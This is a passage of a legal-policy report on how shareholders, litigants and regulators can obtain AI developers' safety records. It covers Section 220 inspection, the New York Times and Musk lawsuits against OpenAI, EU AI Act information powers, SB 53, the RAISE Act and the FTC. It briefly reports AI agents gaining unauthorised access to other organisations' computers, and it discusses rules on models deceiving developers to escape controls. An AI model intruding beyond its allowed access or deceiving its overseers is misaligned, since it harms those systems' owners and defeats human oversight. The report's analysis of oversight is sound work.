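| Anything else, such as directors' emails | The same, and a "compelling need", with clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary and essential |

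In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, a case chiefly about the statute's protections for deals in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest. Micheletti and colleagues note that nobody challenged the inspection rules in that appeal. Those rules are in force, but the court did not rule on whether they are constitutional.

A shareholder who suspects wrongdoing must also show a "credible basis" for the suspicion, which remains easy to do. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and colleagues) describes a 2025 decision in which the Delaware Supreme Court let an Amazon shareholder rely on pending lawsuits and investigations. The same court ruled 3–2 for the shareholder in a case about Paramount. *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility In Section 220 Actions* (Barnard, 2026) explains that judges may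 consider anonymously sourced news reports if the context makes them reliable, and in exceptional circumstances may consider evidence that emerged after the demand.

SB 21 also treats everything the company hands over as part of any complaint the shareholder later files about the same subject, so a shareholder can no longer quote one damning line from the minutes and keep the rest from the judge when the company asks for dismissal. This helps companies with full records but does little for one whose minutes are empty. At that early stage, a company that refuses to produce its emails will also struggle to argue that its directors discussed safety in them.

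### Missing minutes and thin minutes

The first decision to work through the new rules was *Moran v. Unation, Inc* (Wright, 2025). Robert Moran, the former chief executive and largest outside shareholder of Unation, an events platform, asked for the company's records. Unation never sent a lawyer to court, so Wright took Moran's allegations as true and granted nearly everything he wanted. According to Reed Smith's summary of the court's test, a substitute must contain substantially the same information as the missing record and let a reasonable reader draw substantially the same conclusions. Moran got tax returns and valuation papers in place of financial statements. Under the same test, a shareholder whose company kept no minutes of a safety meeting might get the slides, a director's notes or a transcript from note-taking software.

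Dayforce, a payroll software company, did defend itself. In 2025 it agreed to be bought by the private equity firm Thoma Bravo for about $12.3 billion. Before shareholders voted, the company sent them a document describing what directors had discussed about the sale in executive sessions, the parts of a board meeting usually held without management. The minutes showed only that the board had gone into executive session, and the company acknowledged that some sessions had no minutes of their own. Shareholders asked for emails and notes to fill the gaps.

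In August, Magistrate Mitchell (2026) decided in *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc* that the gaps helped give the shareholders a credible basis for investigating. But she refused them the emails and notes because the lack of separate minutes did not establish that other records existed or that the shareholders needed them. She did order Dayforce to produce the financial forecasts its board had reviewed.

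The shareholders had argued that emails and notes could stand in for the missing minutes, which would have meant a lighter burden, but Mitchell applied the heaviest one. If other judges follow her, a minute with little detail may protect a company better than no minute. Suppose an AI developer's minutes contain the single line "the board discussed model safety in executive session". That line could make it harder for a shareholder to get other records in place of minutes, and it would be evidence against the inference that the board never discussed safety. However, her decision has limited authority because it is a magistrate's report, which a judge can reconsider if a party objects, and because it concerned a merger rather than a failure of oversight.

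Judges can also look beyond the minutes at trial. *Another “Minute About Minutes”* (Renck, 2026) describes a second decision from the same day, *NCP v. Odfjell*, in which directors disagreed about whether their board had discussed a matter. The matter was on the agenda and had its own slide, and the meeting had lasted two days. The court found it unlikely that the board had skipped an entire section. An agenda and slides could similarly help an AI developer's board show that it had discussed safety if its minutes did not mention it.

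### Who could inspect an AI developer

Only a company's stockholders and directors can use Section 220. An employee with unexercised options does not qualify, and neither does an investor in a fund that owns the shares, because the fund is the stockholder.

| Developer | State of incorporation at the end of 2025 | Which shareholders could make a demand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | Delaware | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, other investors, and staff who own shares |
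| Anthropic | Delaware | Investors such as Google and Amazon, and staff who own shares |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | Delaware | Any shareholder |
| Meta | Delaware | Any shareholder |
| xAI | Nevada | Shareholders who meet Nevada's thresholds |

Nevada largely limits the right to inspect financial records to shareholders who own at least 15% of a company's shares, and it gives shareholders no general right to see board minutes. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so outside investors now hold their interest in xAI through SpaceX, a Texas corporation. Texas lets shareholders inspect minutes if they have held shares for six months or own a 5% stake, but since 2025 it has excluded most emails and texts from inspection.

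The biggest investors in the private companies are the least likely to sue. Microsoft, Google and Amazon do business with the developers they have invested in, and a lawsuit about safety could reduce the value of their shares. A former employee who kept some stock, as Moran did at Unation, is a more plausible plaintiff.

Private companies can try to prevent shareholder inspection by contract. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Manti v. Authentix* (2021) that sophisticated investors could waive their right to have a court value their shares in a merger. Shareholders can probably waive inspection rights too if the wording is clear, and start-ups often ask staff to do so when granting them stock. A listed company cannot easily impose such a waiver on everyone who buys its shares, because Delaware courts have long refused to let a corporate charter remove inspection rights.

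Even a successful demand may not produce the records that matter most for safety governance. The joint panel that reviewed GPT-4 was not a board committee, so its approvals would be on the closed list only if someone had given them to the board. OpenAI's current safety committee belongs to the nonprofit, a separate corporation, so a shareholder in the operating company could probably see the committee's papers only if they had gone to the operating company's board.

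### Whether model safety is a central risk

A court would probably treat model safety as central at OpenAI and Anthropic, because AI models are almost their entire business, as ice cream was Blue Bell's. The argument is harder to make at Alphabet and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. It could still succeed, since Boeing also sells many products and its shareholders' claim survived a motion to dismiss in 2021.

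The distinction between legal and business risk is a bigger obstacle. Delaware judges expect directors to obey the law but give them wide freedom to take business risks, and Zurn used that distinction to dismiss many of the warnings in the Boeing papers. Releasing a model that might help a criminal could count as a business risk if no law forbade it. Statutes that require a developer to publish and follow a safety framework would change this, because a board that never asked whether staff were following the framework would be ignoring a legal duty. The shareholder would still have to show that the failure had harmed the company, for example through a fine or a lost contract.

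OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A shareholder suing to enforce that balance must generally own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, 2% was worth $10 billion. The threshold should not apply to an oversight claim, which rests on the duty of loyalty owed by directors of every Delaware corporation.

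The status may still help a shareholder argue that safety was central. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the operating company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. Directors bound by that rule could hardly claim that safety was a side issue they had reasonably left to management.

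## Discovery in lawsuits against AI developers

A Delaware shareholder can usually get little beyond formal board papers. A plaintiff whose federal lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss can use discovery to obtain emails, chats, test logs and source code as well.

### From the first request to the deposition

In the earlier example, a customer says an AI developer sold her a feature that its safety panel had never approved. Her lawyers start with written requests. A demand for "all documents about safety" would draw an objection, so they might ask for every record of the panel's discussions of that feature between two dates. The developer normally has 30 days to respond, and if it objects, it must say whether it is withholding any documents.

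The two sides then negotiate whose files the developer will search. Panel members are the obvious choice, but the customer may not know that an engineer outside the panel kept a spreadsheet of its decisions, or that members argued mostly in a shared chat channel. If she ever learns such things, it will probably be from the first batch of documents.

Lawyers then search the documents using keywords, or software that learns from their own decisions about which documents are relevant. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), a federal magistrate judge held that the party producing the documents is generally best placed to choose the search method. Keywords work badly when staff use internal code names. For example, OpenAI used the name Project Giraffe for its internal work on stopping its models from repeating copyrighted text, and no outsider would have guessed that name. A group of publishers led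 by The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. According to their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI first mentioned the name in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email.

Reviewers then remove privileged documents and list them in a privilege log, with enough detail for the other side to challenge each one. A conversation does not become legal advice just because a lawyer was copied into it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises discovery in the publishers' case, rejected OpenAI's confidentiality claims for most of a set of Slack messages and emails. Some concerned the company's deletion of material from Library Genesis, a "shadow library" of books. A customer could similarly challenge a developer's privilege claim over the safety panel's records if the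 developer's lawyer had voted on releases like the panel's other members.

A protective order limits who may see what the developer hands over. The most sensitive material may go only to the other side's lawyers and experts, so the customer might never read the most important documents in her case. A judge can also let the other side inspect material instead of receiving copies. OpenAI let the publishers examine its training data on laptops in a single room in San Francisco, which both sides called the "sandbox".

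Most plans put depositions last, although lawyers often need them earlier. Each side can normally take ten, of up to seven hours each. Under Rule 30(b)(6), the customer can list topics and require the developer to choose someone to testify about them for the company. The developer must prepare that witness with whatever information it can reasonably obtain, so the witness can't answer "I don't know" just because they never asked a colleague. The customer could use this testimony to find out how often the panel wrote down its approvals, which she needs to know before she can argue that a missing record is significant.

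At any stage, the developer can object that the burden of a request outweighs its benefit. The judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help, and the burden of producing it. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a bank objected to restoring old emails from backup tapes. The judge had it restore five tapes first. Those tapes contained enough relevant emails to justify restoring the rest, and she made the plaintiff pay a quarter of that cost.

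### Sampling the discarded documents

The customer still needs to know how much the developer's search missed. She can estimate this by having someone check a random sample of the documents the search rejected.

Suppose the search rejected one million documents, and a reviewer reads 2,400 of them, chosen at random. If 12 of those (0.5%) are relevant, the search missed an estimated 5,000 relevant documents. If it found 15,000 relevant documents, it found about 75% of the estimated total of 20,000. Lawyers call this percentage recall.

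The estimate rests on only twelve documents, so the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,600 to 8,700 (a 95% confidence interval), which would put recall between 63% and 85%. Courts set no fixed minimum for recall. Under a 2018 order in a price-fixing case about chicken, recall of roughly 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review but did not prove that the review was adequate.

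Recall is an estimate of r in the earlier formula for an empty search. In the example with careful panels, lowering r from 90% to 75% cuts the chance that there was no approval, given an empty search, from 63% to 47%. A search that would satisfy many judges could therefore leave the customer just short of the "more likely than not" standard.

The test has a more serious weakness when the dispute is about one document. If the panel's only record of the approval is among the million discarded documents, a sample of 2,400 has about one chance in 400 of including it. Recall also counts every document equally, so a search can score well by finding thousands of calendar invitations while missing the email in which the panel's chair refused to approve the feature.

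Sampling also cannot find files the developer never collected. If nobody searched the engineer's spreadsheet, it won't be among the discarded documents. The publishers suing OpenAI say they faced this problem on a much larger scale.

### The ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to know which of their articles OpenAI had used to train its models, and how often ChatGPT repeated those articles to users. OpenAI held the evidence on both questions.

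Cen, Ismael and Zheng's *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* reports that the New York Times said it had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data in a sandbox when its programs and search results disappeared from one of the machines. The publishers said OpenAI engineers had erased them. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* blames a setup change that the Times had requested, and maintains that no actual data was lost because the Times could run the searches again. The publishers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny facts about their works, in what OpenAI counted as nearly 500 million requests. The sides eventually agreed that OpenAI would search for the publishers' web addresses and for matching runs of six words, though this method can miss an article that another site has paraphrased.

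The dispute over ChatGPT's conversations was more bitter. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to a later order in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), OpenAI replied that it was already preserving tens of billions of conversations, so the comparatively few it had destroyed could not matter much. But even a very large set of surviving logs would understate infringement if users who infringed copyright were more likely to delete their chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein, who is in charge of the case, thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

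The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then refused to hand over all 20 million. OpenAI (2025) objected that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. But the publishers also needed to know how common copying was, and they could not calculate that from the copied articles alone.

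Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports her view that OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk when a protective order already covered the data. OpenAI objected again, and Stein upheld her order in January 2026. Meanwhile, OpenAI had produced the sample with more than 19 billion redactions applied by an AI tool. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version later that month.

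### A deposition contradicts the company

Everyone had accepted the sample partly because OpenAI said it could not readily search its logs. Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, supported this account in five sworn declarations, and OpenAI chose him to testify on its behalf in January 2026. Wang found that he was poorly prepared and that objections from OpenAI's side had obstructed the questioning, so she ordered him to testify for another three and a half hours.

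Monaco testified again on 8 April, after the main period for gathering evidence had closed. In July the News Plaintiffs asked for sanctions, arguing that his answers contradicted what OpenAI had been telling them for two years.

| When | OpenAI's position | What the publishers say they learned |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | It had no tools for searching its training datasets efficiently | It had already searched them for the publishers' articles |
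| May 2025 | It had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content | It had built such tools and used them on ChatGPT conversations |
| February 2026 | It would have to remove identifying details before sharing a store of conversations | It had already removed them from about 78 million conversations |

Outsiders cannot fully check these allegations because the public court documents leave out most of the deposition (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Readers can see OpenAI's earlier statements in full, but they often have only the publishers' description of what Monaco said.

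OpenAI may have been right that it could not search everything, because searching tens of billions of conversations in compressed storage is much harder than searching 78 million that engineers have already copied and cleaned. This is a weaker defence of Monaco's declaration of May 2025, which said OpenAI had no mechanism for searching "a large dataset of output logs", since most people would call 78 million conversations a large dataset.

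OpenAI had also argued that the 78 million conversations came from the same body of data as the sample and added nothing. In March 2026 Wang nevertheless ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against copied text. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), she postponed a decision on an earlier request for sanctions. In May OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million conversations had been available on an inspection machine since April 2025. If that is true, OpenAI did not withhold the data, but it is hard to see why it then spent months opposing production on privacy grounds. The publishers suggest that OpenAI either did not know it had provided the data or knew and kept quiet.

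The publishers want Wang to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to make it pay their costs. They also want her to find that the logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles, forbid OpenAI from arguing otherwise, and tell the jury that the finding is binding. They rely partly on Rule 37(e) and partly on rules against disobeying discovery orders and giving incomplete answers, which do not require proof that OpenAI intended to deprive them of evidence.

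The alleged misconduct is not enough by itself to support the requested finding about copying. Hiding a search tool is evidence that OpenAI feared what a search would show, but it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT copied articles, which the publishers can now measure in the 88 million logs. The case for an inference is stronger for conversations in which ChatGPT looked up current articles on the web. The older logs contain none of these, and the publishers say OpenAI's deletions and substitutions left too few in the sample of 20 million.

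Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the publishers of invading the privacy of people unconnected to the case. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its opposition filed in August, said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on an unprecedented production and that the publishers were trying to avoid proving their case. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that OpenAI described its conduct as routine. The scale of the production is evidence of effort, but it does not explain why Monaco's declarations left out the search tools.

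*OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that Wang asked both sides in July to propose a timetable for their arguments. OpenAI's list of developments in the case, which runs to 30 October, contains no ruling on the motion. The list mainly records OpenAI's successes, so it would probably include a ruling in OpenAI's favour but might leave out one against it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the main question, whether OpenAI's copying was lawful, was still undecided on 2 November.

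Without Monaco's second deposition, the publishers would have had little to counter OpenAI's account of what it could search. A witness has to answer follow-up questions, whereas a company can word a written statement with its lawyers. But the publishers got this testimony only because they could afford years of litigation and had found the name Giraffe in OpenAI's papers. A safety panel's files should be easier to search than ChatGPT's logs because there would be far less material, but a plaintiff would still have to ask about the right files.

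### Asking for evidence one has not seen

A judge wants to know why a claimant needs a document or access to a model. Cen and colleagues argue that in cases about AI, the claimant often cannot explain this without seeing the document or model first. They call the result the "privatization of proof", because companies end up deciding which facts a court can establish.

Two criminal cases about TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA mixtures, show how much access to source code depends on the judge. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court refused to let a defendant see the code, partly because published studies already described and tested the method. In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court allowed access. The court noted that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. The defence could also point to a rival program, where a code review had found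 a design choice that the published method did not mention. AI developers likewise write many of the safety reports on their own models, so *Pickett* would be the more useful precedent for a claimant who wants to test a model.

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for such requests. A judge would first ask whether the claimant can already prove the case and, if not, whether having the same access as the company would make that possible. The judge would then divide the money that the requested access would save the claimant by the financial risk to the company. This ratio would have to be at least as high as the ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the alleged wrong. Finally, the company could offer a less sensitive alternative that serves the same purpose, such as supervised testing.

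The first and third steps resemble what good judges already do. The second would be hard to apply, because nobody has a reliable price for the risk that a model's secrets leak, and the company would supply most of the figures. That step also measures benefit by what the claimant would otherwise spend, which does not reflect how important the disputed fact is.

Unusually, their last step would let a company that considers secrecy paramount accept an adverse inference instead of giving access. A developer might prefer this if its test files contained instructions for making a weapon. The claimant would get a fair chance of winning, but nobody outside the company would learn how the model had performed. A rich developer could also accept the inference to keep an embarrassing result private.

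### Musk v. OpenAI

The evidence in the publishers' case concerns copying. Elon Musk's lawsuit was not a safety case either, but it produced more evidence about safety governance. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a business. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

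Musk's lawyers used testimony about safety to argue that OpenAI had put products ahead of its mission. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on preparing for advanced AI, testified about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, which took place before the joint Deployment Safety Board had reviewed the model. She thought OpenAI needed to establish good habits before its models became more powerful, though she did not think GPT-4 itself had posed a great risk. Tasha McCauley, a former director, said OpenAI's board had lost confidence that it was getting the information it needed to oversee the company.

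On cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI probably needed a great deal of money to pursue its goal. She also conceded that, in her admittedly speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. The first concession helped OpenAI because it meant the commercial business could be explained as a way to fund the mission. The second made Musk look unconvincing as an advocate for safety, but it was irrelevant to whether the panel had reviewed GPT-4 in time.

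The depositions taken before the trial were at least as informative. Mira Murati's answer about the legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo came from one of them. In another, in October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, discussed a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors before they dismissed Altman. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever testified that he had sent it using a form of disappearing email because he feared it would leak, but Musk's lawyers obtained a copy.

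Sutskever also acknowledged that he had checked little of the memo. Most of its screenshots came from Murati, and he had believed some of her accounts without asking the other people involved. He said the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. A reader who had only the memo might have treated it as independent support for Murati's complaints, when much of it repeated them.

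Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers that the jury was not there to decide on the risks of AI, and she limited what Musk's expert Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, could say about them. That was sensible in a case about a charity's purpose, but it also meant that neither side had to show whether OpenAI's tests were any good.

The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The deadline depended on what Musk knew, or should have known, about OpenAI's commercial plans years before he sued. The safety reviews of 2022 and 2023 could not settle that question, so the verdict contains no finding on whether the panel approved all three GPT-4 enhancements, whether anyone had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip review, or whether Altman had misled the board.

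### What reaches outsiders

Discovery gives an outsider better evidence than a company's public statements, but it comes late, and a developer may release many models in the meantime. Altman made his claim about the three approvals in the winter of 2022, and witnesses testified in court about the panel more than three years later. OpenAI had assembled its 78 million conversations by June 2023, and the publishers questioned a properly prepared witness about them in April 2026.

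Much of the evidence also never becomes public. American courts generally give the public a stronger right to see documents that lawyers use in important motions or at trial than documents that the parties merely exchange, which are far more numerous. A settlement can leave the exchanged documents under a protective order permanently. Parties in one case sometimes obtain evidence from another. Musk's lawyers had obtained the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and quoted it in public filings. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to give parts of the journal to the publishers and authors suing it.

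A plaintiff must also have the right to sue. In federal court, this usually requires showing a concrete injury, as the Supreme Court emphasised in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The Times can point to its copied articles, and the customer can point to the money she paid. Someone who merely fears that a developer is skipping its safety reviews has no such injury, so they cannot use discovery to find out whether it is.

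Plaintiffs must also disclose their own records. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the prompts behind the examples of copying in the Times's complaint, and to question the consultant who had worked on them. The request was reasonable, because prompts designed to extract an article are weak evidence of how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. But the prospect of similar requests could deter a former employee who kept notes about a skipped review, or a small company that depends on the developer's models, from suing.

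## Regulators' powers to demand records from AI developers

A regulator can ask for a developer's safety records before anyone has been injured, but it needs a statute that covers the developer and the subject. The European Commission's power to demand records about general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2026. In the United States, the states have done much of the oversight. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had obstructed his investigation.

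### What the EU AI Act requires providers to write down

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the Commission in charge of supervising general-purpose models, the kind that power ChatGPT. The Commission's AI Office handles the daily supervision.

Under Article 53, a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) must draw up and keep up to date technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. It must give this documentation to the AI Office on request. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market.

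Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, document their attempts to make the models misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, and record and report serious incidents. The technical documentation for these models must describe the evaluation methods and results in detail.

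If a provider of such a model announces that it tested for dangerous capabilities but has no results to show, the lack of documentation is itself a breach, so the Commission would not have to prove that the test never happened. The Act resembles California's rule for auditors, except that the Act penalizes missing documentation without presuming anything about whether the work was done.

Neither article requires a provider to keep minutes of its safety panel. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 comes closer. Its signatories promise to keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessments and to send the AI Office a report on each model explaining why they judged its risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show its compliance with the Act in another way.

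### From a request to a fine

The AI Office can begin with an informal exchange, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the Commission wants a binding answer, it sends a request under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. A safety panel's minutes, if they exist, could fall into the second category.

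Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the answers are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface, or to the source code. This access, which few private litigants could get, lets the Commission check whether a safeguard works. But testing a model provides little evidence of whether a panel reviewed an earlier version of it.

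Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a provider meet its documentation duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies whether a provider breaks the Act's substantive rules, ignores an information request, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, denies access to the model or refuses a measure under Article 93. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must first let the provider respond to preliminary findings.

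None of these articles lets the Commission treat a provider's silence as proof of another breach. The Commission can fine a provider for not answering, and it can find a breach of the documentation duties if the documents do not exist. But if it suspects that the provider failed to reduce a known risk, it needs evidence of that failure. EU lawmakers have written a stronger rule for anti-dumping cases, in which the Commission investigates whether foreign firms sell goods in Europe too cheaply. When a firm withholds information, the Commission may decide on the "facts available", and the result may be worse for the firm than if it had cooperated.

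The Commission can still rely on circumstantial evidence. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a case about a cement cartel, the Court of Justice accepted that investigators may have to infer a secret agreement from coincidences and fragmentary evidence. Under the AI Act, an unexplained gap in a provider's files could count as circumstantial evidence, but the Commission would still bear the burden of proof.

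A provider can gain by refusing to hand over records. One with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Suppose its internal messages would prove a breach that the Commission would punish with a €400 million fine, and the fine for withholding them would be €50 million. If the Commission has no other evidence, the provider saves €350 million by refusing. An adverse inference would remove that saving. So would a much larger fine for refusing, but the Commission would have to defend that fine as proportionate.

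Regulators can impose large fines for misleading answers. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it during the WhatsApp merger review about whether Facebook could match users' accounts on the two services. The merger's approval remained in place.

The AI Act also lacks some tools that the Commission has under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission can inspect a company's premises and impose daily penalties until the company answers. Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 of the AI Act include neither power. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can also order a platform to keep documents. In January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of women and children with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, the Commission ordered X to retain all its internal documents and data about Grok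 until the end of the year. It opened a formal investigation later that month.

A preservation order of that kind establishes when the duty to preserve began, which American litigants often have to argue about. It also removes the excuse that nobody knew the documents would matter.

### The Commission's first inquiries

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and other developers disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, most prominently those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission began sending requests to AI companies in August. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, which cited Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies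 as soon as that month.

The companies' best legal defence may be that these agents were still being tested. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model is on the market or in service, and The Next Web notes that some lawyers think this exclusion covers the incidents. If those lawyers are right, a request about the experiments would fall outside Article 91, since the Commission can only ask for what it needs to assess compliance with the Act.

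The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is released, but the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Although an agent that escapes into another company's servers is operating in the real world, this exception fits the case poorly, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. Article 55 is a stronger basis for applying the Act. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. A provider whose earlier models are already on the European market might owe that duty while it tests a new version of them. The parties would then have a factual dispute over whether an experimental model counts as a version of a released one, and the provider would hold the training records needed to settle it.

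### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, how it uses the results to decide whether to release a model, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the rules. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its own models.

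SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is complying with its framework. A claim that a safety panel had approved a model could fall under this rule if the framework required the approval. The law protects statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and would have to prove the statement false. The Federal Trade Commission does not have to prove a claim false under its substantiation rule for advertisers.

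SB 53 imposes only a limited duty to retain records. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law has no general rule that a developer must keep its test logs or the minutes of its safety panel. A developer can therefore avoid storing anything extra by writing a vague report that needs no redaction. A developer that promises in its framework to record its approvals breaks the law if it doesn't, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave the promise out.

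New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and avoid false statements. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and to keep the records for five years after they stopped deploying the model. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced much of the text with wording modelled on California's law, which has no such requirement. Illinois has instead ordered annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

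The two states also set different deadlines for reporting what their laws define as "critical safety incidents". California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will allow 72 hours.

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, Mission Local reports. Most of the law's incident categories require that someone was hurt or that a catastrophe happened. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

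The absence of a report in the state's files is therefore weak evidence about what happened inside a developer. In the earlier formula, d, the chance that a real event leaves a record, is close to zero for any incident below the threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She could not easily find out, because a compliant developer with nothing to report and a developer that hides its incidents both file nothing. OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger SB 53.

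### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Fortune reported the complaint and OpenAI's reply.

OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project interpreted the company's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model behaving deceptively or working against its developer. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combine high cyber capability with the ability to act on their own for long periods. It thought GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, though it had no definitive test and had relied on indirect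 measures. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it complied with SB 53.

Both sides argued from published documents. That is a success for the law, because without the framework the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare the release with. But the documents don't show which reading OpenAI's staff held before the launch. A dated record showing that they had adopted the narrower reading before they saw the model's cyber results would help OpenAI considerably. A record showing that someone had proposed it the night before release would suggest that the company had changed the rule to fit the model. SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to have either record, and the Midas Project had no right to ask for one. The attorney general has that right, but his office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

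### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Reports in late September pointed to a widening FTC investigation of OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The agency has two main ways to get records. A civil investigative demand works like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and testimony from a company or person the agency is investigating. An order under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act requires a company to write a special report, even if the agency does not suspect it of wrongdoing. In September 2025, the agency sent such orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including OpenAI.

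The FTC cannot itself punish a company for ignoring a civil investigative demand. It must ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company risks contempt if it then disobeys the court. But if a developer advertised a safety test and answers the demand by saying it has no record of the test, under the substantiation rule that answer is strong evidence of a violation.

| Who is asking | What they can demand | What the developer must already have written | What follows from a refusal |
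|---|---|---|---|
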